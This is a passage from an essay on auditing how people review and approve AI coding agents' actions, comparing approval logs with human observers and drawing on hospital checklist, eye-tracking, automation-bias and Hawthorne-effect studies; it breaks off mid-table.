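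This is a mixed result for someone designing an observation form. The observers found a failure that signatures would have hidden, but their category "primed" didn't distinguish which checks were worth making.

### Records of checking that improve when checking may not

In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses carry out the second check and what makes them more likely to do so. They complain that researchers often count a documented second check as a real one. Two programmes in the review illustrate this problem.

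Hospodar introduced signature stickers for insulin doses on two American rehabilitation units, along with training and posters. Signed double-checks rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. The auditors looked at the charts, so the nurses may have been checking more often or just signing more often.

In the second, Raja Lope and colleagues secretly observed nurses in a Malaysian intensive-care unit for newborns, before and after a programme of feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure. Several steps improved, but the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79.3% to 4.7%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't like to interrupt one. A manager who had only the lecture attendance list would have expected that share to rise.

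Observers also found that the gaps were in particular steps. Alsulami and colleagues watched nurses at a British children's hospital, where adherence was above 90% for 11 of the 15 steps in a double-check. It was 30% for independent calculation of the dose, arguably the step where a second person is most useful. A single "double-checked" box for the whole procedure would hide this difference.

An observer can see that a check took place and still not know whether it was any good. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check, before anyone gave the drug, but they caught none. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. An observer with a form would have marked that step "checked". The researchers knew the check had failed because they could compare the drug with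 what it should have been.

A low count of visible checks can also make people look more careless than they are. In the exercise reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of only one of seven double-check items, yet they identified or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards set for them. The simulation may have put them on their guard, and they might have caught fewer on a real ward.

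### Ticked boxes in the operating room

Surgical checklists allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can check the completed form against what they saw. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) did this at their own hospital for *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* Compliance was 100% according to patients' notes but 3.5% according to observers.

How alarming that is depends on what counts as compliance. Under an all-or-nothing standard, a team that completed each of 20 items 85% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole list in only about 4% of operations, so a very low score can come from teams that complete most items. The 100% in the notes is harder to excuse, because under any standard the hospital could not have learned from them that anything needed to improve. Observed compliance rose to 63% after the hospital replaced the paper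 form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and adjusted the process to their feedback.

The gap was smaller in the Copenhagen operations, where Møller and colleagues saw on video about half as many completed items as the records showed. The records correctly showed that every team had gone through the first two parts of the checklist, and they overstated completion of the third only modestly (93% against 80%). They understated two items. For example, every team confirmed the patient's identity aloud, but nurses ticked it in only 39 of the 45 operations. The records were least accurate on the details within each part, and they did not cover whether people were paying attention. On the video, an average of 76% of those present had stopped what they were doing to take part.

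Observers don't always find serious problems that records miss. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* reports high compliance with the pause that teams take before the first incision, so a hospital's paperwork would have been roughly right about whether the pause took place. Teams stopped ten of these pauses because of a safety concern, which shows that someone was paying attention. But at least one person was actively distracted in 10.2% of all the pauses observed, which no checklist would have recorded.

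The comparison with approval logs is also weaker because an approval log records only that someone clicked "approve", which is normally true. A nurse who ticks "presentation of team" is claiming that the team introduced itself, and that claim can be false. The hospital studies are therefore mainly a warning against treating the click as proof of checking, or adding a compulsory box marked "I have read the full command". Reviewers would soon tick that box by habit, which would add false entries to a log that had only been incomplete.

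### Asking the staff

Surveys and interviews can reveal gaps between recorded and actual practice without direct observation. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in Canada and concluded that staff often documented checklists as complete when they weren't. In Colorado, hospitals reported that using the checklist was standard practice. A statewide survey first suggested otherwise, and trained observers then went into ten hospitals to check, according to Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

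People will often admit that a record is wrong, at least to an outsider. Many developers also admit that they approve agents' actions without close review. A company that wants to know whether it has a problem at all should probably ask its reviewers first, which is cheap and doesn't require watching anyone's screen.

People are less reliable about patterns in their own behaviour. When Alsulami and colleagues surveyed 48 nurses in Britain, 45 said that double-checking was no different at weekends. The same group's observers found that nurses made significantly more of the checks at weekends, and observers in Sydney found the same. The nurses had no obvious reason to lie, but each saw only her own shifts and wasn't keeping count. Most missed the pattern, yet 41 of the 48 named interruptions as an obstacle, and having fewer interruptions may well be why nurses made more of the checks at weekends.

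A developer might truthfully report in a survey that she gets careless when she is busy, without realizing that she never opens test results after four in the afternoon. An ordinary log could confirm part of this by showing that she approves actions faster late in the day. Only an observer, or a log that also recorded which pages she opened, could show that she doesn't open the test results.

### Police officers and radiologists

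Researchers watched people decide whether to accept an AI system's output long before coding agents existed. The technology in two of these field studies is now outdated, but the studies are still useful examples of what an observer can add.

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) attended six of the force's ten trials. Cameras scanned passers-by and compared their faces with a watchlist. When the system signalled a possible match, officers were supposed to judge whether it was credible before anyone stopped the person. Of the 42 matches that the researchers could assess, officers judged 26 credible. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system had misidentified 14 of the people stopped and correctly identified eight.

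A good log could have supplied all of those numbers. It would also have shown that officers rejected 16 matches, so they weren't accepting everything the system proposed. By watching in person, the researchers also saw how decisions were made. Officers on the street sometimes moved to stop someone before the control room had finished assessing the match, and the researchers described a "presumption to intervene". A log of such a case might list an alert, a decision and a stop, in that order, even though the decision had hardly mattered.

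Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first impression and came without explanations. In only one department did radiologists consistently use the AI results in their final judgements, which they did by questioning the results and trying to relate them to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI results didn't affect their decisions.

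If the hospital had logged only the tool's result and the final diagnosis, a manager could not have told from a match whether the radiologist had questioned the result and been persuaded, or ignored it and reached the same answer alone. The manager might have mistaken the second case for rubber-stamping, even though the radiologist had done all the work herself. Agreement between a person and a machine is poor evidence of how much either contributed, so the researchers had to spend time in the departments to find out.

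These systems reported results and left people to act, whereas an agent acts as soon as someone approves. Newer field research has studied software developers, and Park and colleagues could tell by watching whether a developer was following what an agent was doing or just waiting for it. But nobody appears to have published a study that compares an approval log with an observer's notes on the same approvals, or an account of a workplace programme that observes approvals the way airlines observe cockpits. The case that observers of agent approvals would find more therefore has to rest on evidence from these older settings and on reasoning about likely failures.

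### Which failures would an approval log reveal?

Teams can detect some failures without an observer. For example, they can find approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the request by comparing each request's length with the time taken to answer it, as long as they also check that the agent hadn't already shown the reviewer the same text. Other failures leave less evidence in the logs.

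| What the reviewer does | In an approval log | To an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a long script within a second of first seeing it | Clear from the times | Clear, but adds little |
| Approves faster and faster through the afternoon | Clear as a pattern, without the reason | May show the reason, such as a growing queue |
| Never opens the hidden part of a long command | Missing, unless the software records that click | Clear |
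| Asks the agent whether its action is safe, then approves | Looks like a long, careful pause | Clear |
| Looks up a file with a similar name to the right one | Looks like a long, careful pause | Clear only if the observer knows the files |
| Reads the command and misunderstands it | Looks like a long, careful pause | Usually invisible |

Asking the agent deserves the most attention because it is easy and feels like checking. Suppose an agent proposes emptying a folder that it has identified as temporary storage. The reviewer types "Is this safe to run?" The agent replies that the folder holds only temporary files, and she approves after 40 seconds. She has made a primed check, in which the agent supplied the answer about its own work. If the agent was wrong about the folder when it proposed the command, its answer is probably wrong too.

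Some questions to an agent produce answers that the reviewer can read and judge for herself. One example is "List the files this would delete, with the date of the last change to each", though she is still trusting the agent to run the right listing. An observer should therefore write down what the reviewer asked and what she did with the reply. A note of only "Consulted the agent" would not show which kind of question she asked.

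Reviewers are often primed because many approval requests come with the agent's own short description of the command, such as "Remove temporary files". A hurried reviewer may read that and skip the command itself. An observation form could use the nurses' distinction by recording, for each check, whether the reviewer consulted anything besides the agent's account of what it was doing, such as the server's list of branches, the backup page or a colleague who knows the system.

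Better logs could capture much of this. Software can record whether the reviewer opened the full command, and many agents already save the conversation, so anyone can find "Is this safe to run?" by reading it later. Most of the "clear" entries in the observer's column could then be "clear" in the log's column too. The observer would keep an advantage only for what happens outside the recorded tools, such as a question to a colleague, a search on a phone or a second chatbot in another window.

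That reply is mostly right, but somebody has to know which events to record. Suppose a team observes 200 approvals and finds 90, excluding those the observers marked "cannot tell", in which the reviewer made no check of her own. A rule that flags very fast approvals picks out 30 of the 200, including 28 of the 90 unchecked approvals (31%). In the other two, the reviewer had read the script while the agent was writing it. If the observers' notes show that in another 40 of the 90 the reviewer had simply asked the agent, the team can start searching saved conversations for that question. Together the two rules would find 68 of the 90, about three quarters, without an observer.

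If the observers had found only five failures that the speed rule missed, the team would have good reason to stop observing and rely on the log. A team could settle whether it needs observers with a small trial, but it would have to repeat the trial when the agent or the prompt changed, since reviewers may find new ways to avoid reading.

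## Whether an observer can tell a real check from a glance

If a reviewer never opens a test result, an observer can be fairly sure that he didn't read it. It's harder to know whether he read it if he did open it. If he scrolls to the bottom, pauses for eight seconds and clicks "approve", he may have found the line confirming that the copy succeeded and worked out that the deletion was now safe. He may also have been thinking about something else, and the observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

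An observer can see that a reviewer opened the right page, but can't be sure the reviewer thought about what was on it, because any movement of the hands or face can also occur when someone's mind is elsewhere. The observer can therefore give credit to a reviewer who daydreamed with the page open, or mark down an expert who understood the command in half a second.

Being busy doesn't prove that a person is thinking, either. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users before running an experiment on how people oversee a coding agent. One interviewee said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the user mostly typed replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

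### Following the eyes

An eye tracker seems the obvious tool to help an observer tell a real check from a glance. It uses a camera, usually fixed to the screen or built into a pair of glasses, to estimate where a person is looking. When people read, their eyes stop, typically for a fifth of a second or longer, and then jump. Researchers call the stops fixations and the jumps saccades, and believe that people take in information mainly during fixations. They often treat a long total fixation time as a sign that someone is thinking about what they see, and short saccades as a sign that they are reading closely instead of skipping about.

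*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to test whether developers review code differently when they think an AI wrote it. The researchers asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as written by a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with the label and others saw the same segment without it.

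Participants looked longer at complicated code when it was labelled. On one 25-line segment they fixated for about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%, while on very short segments the label made almost no difference. The length of their saccades didn't change. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, though 20 of the 32 said their approach was the same for labelled and unlabelled code.

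The researchers conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. This conclusion relies heavily on saccade length, the distance the eyes jump between fixations, as the measure of thoroughness. A developer who stops at a difficult condition and works through both outcomes is more thorough in the ordinary sense, even if his eyes then jump the usual distance to the next line.

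The study could have helped to settle this if the researchers had scored whether participants found the faults planted in the files. They didn't, and they told participants in advance that they wouldn't. The extra 15 seconds might have exposed several faults or none. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers who fixated on faulty code for longer also found more bugs, although people may stare at a fault because they have already noticed it.

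The paths that people's eyes took revealed more than the averages did. Each label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Those who treated the instruction as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the two matched, which is close to a visible trace of someone comparing an effect with an intention. If an approval prompt showed the user's original request beside the agent's command, an eye tracker could record whether the reviewer looked from one to the other, though a reviewer who did might still miss a mismatch.

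Dissanayake and colleagues compared gaze with results in an experiment where 36 people wore eye-tracking glasses while using a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, so participants could find it only by reading closely, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at those tasks.

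Across the whole group, participants made fewer fixations a minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute in the task where they fixed it. A company that set a pass mark for fixations would mostly be sorting people by how their eyes normally move. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish the two outcomes.

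Time was a better guide. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair, which people who noticed nothing had no reason to attempt. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that participants were reading or reasoning, though some may have been waiting for the agent to make the repair.

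People can also read too much into gaze. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an AI assistant that used eye movements to guess when a reader needed help. Several users said it mistook rereading and cross-checking for confusion. An auditor could easily make the opposite mistake and take confusion for care. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 students spread their attention over code changes differently depending on whether the label named a senior or a junior author, but their performance did not differ significantly. The paper contradicts itself about what the participants did, so it deserves little weight.

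Few developers have an eye tracker on their desks, so a company would probably have to use webcams. Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) present a research prototype in *GAZEAIDE* that uses a webcam to estimate how long a developer looks at each line of code. They describe its records as estimates of exposure, "not fixations or understanding", and have yet to evaluate its accuracy for single lines during natural reading. Even accurate estimates for each line might not show whether a developer looked at the dangerous part of a command, which may be an option five characters long. European law also limits what an employer may infer from a worker's face and eyes.

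### Looking without seeing

Even a perfect eye tracker couldn't show whether a reviewer noticed something, because people can look straight at a thing and fail to see it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small lumps that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule in the last set. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

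People can look at something and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) adapts a two-stage account of it from Wolfe's later work. Features such as colour or shape first draw a person's attention to a place, and the person then has to recognise what is there. The second stage can fail even when the first succeeds.

It would be unfair to call the radiologists careless, since they were looking for nodules and the gorilla had no medical significance. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology, and some of the objects researchers used would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. Similarly, a reviewer checking that a command points to the right folder might look at an option that also deletes the backups without noticing it.

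In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied a task closer to approving an agent's actions. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When part of it failed, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the student could accept the diagnosis or order a different repair. The screen hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so the researchers had a complete record of which readings each student opened. They had also warned the students that the aid could be wrong.

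The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, including 11 who had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. An observer with a form would have marked all 11 as having made every check. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without the aid got it right.

The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. An observer could look for this change of pace, but it appears only when the diagnosis is wrong. During the correct diagnoses, the two groups spent about the same time on each reading, so watching them do routine work wouldn't have shown who would miss the mistake.

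To find out whether the 11 students had seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. This time 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the readings they needed. Only one of the five could report the contradiction, and he gave no clear reason for ignoring it. The other four remembered the readings wrongly. Three of them said that nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.

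People who supervise AI agents also miss things that are on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that users missed small but consequential errors in a long display of an agent's steps. Several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues in interviews that they skip the agent's displayed reasoning or give up on it because there is too much. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they pay less attention once an agent has worked reliably several times.

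Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They had the mammogram in front of them, so an observer would have seen an expert examining the evidence. Some may have seen the right answer and deferred to the AI, which an observer couldn't have detected either.

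A recent failure seems to make people check more carefully. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, nine of the 44 students for whom the aid had always been right accepted its first wrong diagnosis, while two of the 44 who had already seen it fail once accepted a later one. The effect may be short-lived in other settings. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. Still, an observer who visits a team the week after an accident may see unusually good checking.

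Visible checks are still worth recording. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people who verify more, for instance by looking up drug references, tend to follow bad automated advice less often.

### How much a visible check proves

Some invented figures show how to weigh these findings together. Suppose reviewers scrutinise 30% of the requests they approve. They make a visible check, such as opening the full command, in 95% of the approvals they scrutinise. They also make it in 40% of the others, out of habit or because they look without taking anything in. In 1,000 approvals, that gives:

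| | Visible check | No visible check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutinised | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Not scrutinised | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 565 | 435 | 1,000 |

Before watching, the observer should put the probability that an approval was scrutinised at 30%. If she sees a check, Bayes' rule gives

P(scrutiny | check) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 50%

If she sees no check, the probability is 15 / 435, or about 3%, compared with even odds when she sees a completed one. Observation is therefore better for detecting missing checks than for confirming real ones.

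The contrast depends on the kind of check and on the team:

| Case | Scrutinised overall | Check made when scrutinising | Check made otherwise | Scrutiny, if she sees the check | Scrutiny, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 95% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| A more careful team | 80% | 95% | 40% | 90% | 25% |
| A check that people seldom make out of habit | 30% | 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
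| A check that people can make silently | 30% | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |

In the careful team, reviewers properly scrutinised a quarter of the approvals that had no visible check, so an observer who accused them of rubber-stamping those approvals would often be wrong. Observers would often make the same mistake where people can check silently, such as by reading a database name already on the screen, so the observation form needs a "cannot tell" rating.

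The third case suggests what to put on the form. Scrolling to the end of a script is a poor choice, because a bored reviewer does it too. Looking up who last edited a file the agent proposes to delete is better, because few people would bother unless they were thinking about the deletion.

These figures also show how far a report to management could mislead. Reviewers made a visible check in 56.5% of the approvals in the first table, nearly twice the share they scrutinised. If the company knew how often people make the check with and without scrutiny, it could correct the total:

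share scrutinised = (0.565 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.30

This gives the correct share of the team's approvals that involved a real check, but doesn't identify which ones did. To get the 95% and 40% figures, the company needs some evidence of what reviewers were thinking.

### Thinking aloud

A reviewer who talks while he works gives the observer some evidence of a real check. If he asks, "it deletes the old column, but has the copy finished?", he has almost certainly understood the script.

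Talking may change the work less than one might expect. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled many earlier experiments in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* and found that people who only voiced their thoughts performed about as well as people who worked in silence, though they took longer. People who had to describe or explain their thinking performed better than those who worked in silence. An observer should therefore ask reviewers to say whatever they are thinking, but avoid asking why they are approving something, because that question may produce the scrutiny the observer came to measure. Yabesi and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when someone is listening.

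Silence is hard to interpret. An experienced developer may recognise a harmless command too quickly to put anything into words, while a beginner talks through every option. The observer would then have a fuller record of the beginner and might think the beginner was more careful.

After a dozen requests, an approver who is thinking aloud may say only "reading the command, looks fine". That describes what he is doing, and he could say it while thinking about something else. The observer should give credit only for remarks about what the action would do or whether anyone wanted it, because scoring how much he says would reward chatter.

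### Pointing and calling

Japanese train drivers point at signals and say their state aloud, and other railway staff do the same with the things they check. Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute reported in 1994 that pointing and calling cut errors in a simple task by almost 85%. Approving a database migration is more complex, and the habit probably helps most where people would otherwise look at the wrong thing or not look at all.

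When approving an action, the reviewer could put the cursor on the database's name and say "customers, live", then move to the time of the last backup and say "three o'clock this morning". The observer could then rate checks that would otherwise be invisible. The reviewer should always say the value itself, because saying "checked" would be no better than ticking a box.

Asking reviewers to point and call only during a visit would make the visit unrepresentative, since the practice is meant to change how people work. It makes more sense as a permanent rule for a few dangerous kinds of request. The observer would then see the ordinary procedure, provided reviewers also follow it when nobody is there. A reviewer working alone at home may soon feel silly and stop. Typing the value into a box would feel less odd and leave a record, though the reviewer could paste it without reading it.

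The person can also start calling out what he expects instead of what he sees. The three students who remembered a normal flow of nitrogen would presumably have called it normal too. The observer can catch a wrong call, but only if she reads the value herself as he says it. If the database is "customers, live" 200 times in a row, a correct call is weak evidence that he looked. A company could occasionally plant a harmless request that names a different database and see whether the call changes.

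### Stating the expected effect before approving

Pointing and calling covers facts on the screen. Before approving an action, a reviewer could write the kind of prediction that Sabri's poster proposes, to show that he has worked out what the action will do.

There is little direct evidence for this with agents. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a related experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from an AI that gave wrong assessments. The AI's support reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement. A reviewer has to see a command before he can judge it, but the prompt could hide the agent's description of it until he has written his prediction. If the description is visible, he can copy it, and his answer will be primed, like that of a nurse who has just heard the dose.

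The prediction also has to be specific enough to be wrong. "Deletes old branches" would be true whether the agent was about to delete branches on the developer's machine or her colleagues' branches on the server. Someone can mark "Deletes 14 branches on the server" right or wrong. A prompt could ask for the place and the number rather than a general description.

Writing a prediction makes people think harder, so it is a safeguard as well as a measurement. If the team does it every day, the results will describe how people normally work, but reviewers will take longer over every request. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, other safeguards against automation bias, including prompts that remind people to verify, have had little success.

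Repetition is the most likely cause of decay. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* cites research showing that people quickly get used to repeated warnings that look alike, and reviewers would probably get used to a prediction box that appears before every command. They would keep a stock sentence for each type of request, or have a chatbot write one. Showing the box only for deletions and changes to live systems would slow this down. An auditor could also look for identical predictions attached to commands that did different things.

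### A question just after the decision

An observer could instead wait until the reviewer has approved a request, then hide the screen and ask him about it. This doesn't disturb the decision as long as he doesn't expect the question, and it has the most direct evidence of any method. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, five students opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, and four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Of the 77 who caught the mistake, only four had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

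Five people is a very small group, and a contradiction is easy to remember once someone has noticed it. A careful reviewer might forget the details of a safe request within seconds because nothing in it stood out. A poor answer doesn't prove carelessness, since four of the students with faulty memories had caught the error. The observer should treat the answer as one more piece of evidence.

A correct answer to a question about the command can still be useful evidence of scrutiny. About half of the 565 approvals with a visible check in the first table were scrutinised. If reviewers can answer correctly after 90% of the approvals they scrutinised and 30% of the others, a correct answer raises the probability of scrutiny from 50% to about 75%. This assumes that people who opened the command without thinking about it know no more than others who didn't scrutinise it. They probably know a little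 more, so the true gain would be smaller.

An observer should ask about the action, because asking "are you confident that was right?" would be nearly useless. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed a hidden defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. An observer therefore can't compare one reviewer's four out of five with another's, but a drop from a reviewer's usual four to a two might be worth asking about.

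Good questions are about important facts missing from the agent's summary. "Which database was that?" tests whether the approver read the name. "What would customers have lost if the copy had failed halfway?" tests whether he worked out the effect, though a new employee might not know even after reading every line. The observer can grade the answers against the command on a short scale, much as Qiao and colleagues graded developers' explanations. She should write the question and the marking scheme before she hears the answer, or she may be generous to a colleague who sounds confident.

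After the first question, the reviewer may memorise whatever he thinks the observer will ask about next. The students in the experiment answered their questions once, at the end of the session, and could not know when it would end. An observer could copy this by choosing one approval at random, asking about it immediately and rating no approvals after it. She would get only one answer per visit, so she would have to visit many reviewers to collect a useful number, and they would talk to one another about the questions.

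Once reviewers know that the observer asks for the name of the database, they will have it ready. The observer can vary the questions and base them on the particular command. This makes them harder to prepare for, but also harder to compare, since one person may get an easy question and another a hard one. If a team's answers improve over several months while its reviewers catch no more planted tests than before, they have probably only learned to answer the questions.

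## Whether reviewers act normally when watched and promised no punishment

A reviewer who prepares for the observer's questions is behaving differently because someone is watching. This is called reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers did early studies of workers. It tends to make an audit's results too favorable, because reviewers can guess what the observer hopes to see. Someone who knows he should open the full command will probably do so more often with a colleague beside him. The observer may then report that the team is careful, and the company may leave a bad prompt unchanged.

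Mistakes seen during observation are better evidence of how a reviewer normally works than good behavior is. A reviewer who ignores the test result while a colleague sits next to him with a form probably ignores it when he is alone too, although nerves can make people forget things.

Like its American counterpart, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) warns that "the act of being observed may affect how the process or procedure is performed". The IAASB, the international board that wrote the original standard, is revising it, and its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December. The current standard doesn't give the size of the effect, but hospitals have measured it.

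### Hand hygiene in and out of an auditor's sight

Hospitals send auditors to watch whether staff clean their hands, and some also have dispensers that count every use. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) used such dispensers in two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the auditors went.

| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
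|---|---|
| Within sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| The same dispensers a week earlier | 1.07 |

In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the hand-cleaning rate was 1.50, so auditors weren't just arriving at busy times. Staff cleaned their hands more in the hallways, where the auditor could see them, but the rate inside patients' rooms didn't change significantly. A reviewer might likewise take more care over requests on the screen the observer is watching than over those that arrive on the reviewer's phone.

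In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found about 2.5 times as many uses in the room nearest the auditor, but they found no effect beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), a trained student openly watched staff in a German intensive care unit on ten mornings. Antiseptic dispensers in the same rooms recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour on those mornings and 2.6 at the same hours on other days. The student saw staff clean their hands on 70% of the occasions that called for it. The researchers reduced that figure by 24% to estimate an ordinary rate of about 53%, but dispenser use was a third lower on other days, which would put the ordinary rate at about 47%. By either estimate, the audit made staff look much more careful than they usually were. Dispenser use returned to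 its old level as soon as the student left.

Being watched by the student changed how often staff cleaned their hands, but they used about the same amount of disinfectant each time.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies, most of them poorly reported, and found estimates from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. The lowest came from intensive care, where staff may clean their hands more carefully anyway. But in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system in a Brazilian intensive care unit measured compliance at 70.6% with a human observer present and 40.3% without one.

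The gap may also grow when staff know exactly what the auditor is counting. According to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, open observers recorded compliance 7 to 16 percentage points higher than secret observers in studies before 2009. After an international list of five occasions for cleaning hands became standard that year, the gap was 30 to 34 points. Other things changed too, but publishing the observation form could similarly widen the gap for reviewers, who would know which acts to perform.

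*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that affect how much being watched changes behavior: many chances to comply, low initial compliance, and an easy act. Opening the full text of a command probably meets all three, so a company should expect observation to have a large effect on that part of the form.

### Doctors who learned about the camera

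In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while slowly withdrawing a camera from the bowel. The doctor can easily rush this, and the written report doesn't show how carefully they looked.

The Philippine Star's *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012) reports that Rex and colleagues secretly recorded colonoscopies by seven doctors, then told the doctors they would be recorded for quality review and recorded them again. An expert scored 98 recordings without knowing which period each came from. The average time spent inspecting the bowel rose from 4.9 to 7.3 minutes, and the average quality score rose from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5. All seven doctors improved. They were reacting to recordings that would be watched later, so session review can also change what people do, even with no observer in the room.

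The extra care people take when they are watched can improve their work. At a hospital in Basel, nurses secretly timed seven doctors' colonoscopies for four and a half months, then timed them openly for as long again. *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) reports that the median withdrawal time in examinations with nothing to remove rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes, and the share shorter than the recommended six minutes fell from 85% to 13%. The doctors found adenomas in 36.0% of patients when they knew about the timing, compared with 21.4% before.

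One period came after the other, so something else may have changed between them. The doctors also had to estimate their own times in the second period, which may have made them more careful. But their work does seem to have improved when they knew someone was timing them, and not just to have looked better.

The improvement was good for the patients seen in those months, but a hospital that audited only the second period would have misjudged its ordinary care. It is unclear whether agent approvals would improve in the same way. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

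Secret observation avoids some of this, but Purssell and colleagues note that staff who discover it may become mistrustful and resentful, and European privacy law makes it hard for an employer to justify. It also doesn't stay secret for long. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, hospital observers had a cover story but stayed for only 15 minutes at a time, because earlier work had found that staff tend to clean their hands more when observers stay longer.

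A better option is to tell people about the recording but not exactly when it will happen. The doctors studied in *Cecal retroflexion is infrequently performed in routine practice* gave written consent and knew that recorders were in the procedure rooms, but nobody told them which examinations were being recorded during the six weeks. Reviewers could agree to something similar. They might be more careful throughout the study, but they couldn't save their best work for the recorded sessions.

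### Using the approval log to measure reactivity

The hospital studies were possible because the dispensers kept counting after the auditor left. An approval log can also track behavior when no observer is present, if it records an act such as opening the full details of a request. A company can then compare reviewers' behavior in observed sessions with their behavior at the same hours on days with no observer. It should choose the observed days at random, exclude at least the first hour after each visit from the comparison, and tell reviewers in advance how it will use the log.

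Suppose ten reviewers opened the full details in 62% of observed approvals and 41% of unobserved ones. The gap is 21 percentage points, but it may have more than one cause. In this invented case the company ignored the advice about random days and sent observers when it expected risky work:

| Type of request | Details opened, observed | Details opened, unobserved |
|---|---|---|
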